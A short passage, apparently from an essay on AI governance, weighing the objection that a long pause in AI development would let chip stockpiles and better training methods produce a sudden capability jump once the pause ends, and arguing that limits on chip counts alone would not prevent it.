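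Another objection is that during a long pause, companies would keep buying chips and improving their methods, then train a far more powerful model as soon as the pause ended. A staggered restart would reduce this jump in ability, but only if it also limited how capable the first new models could be. Limiting the number of chips used would not be enough, because better methods could get much more out of each chip.
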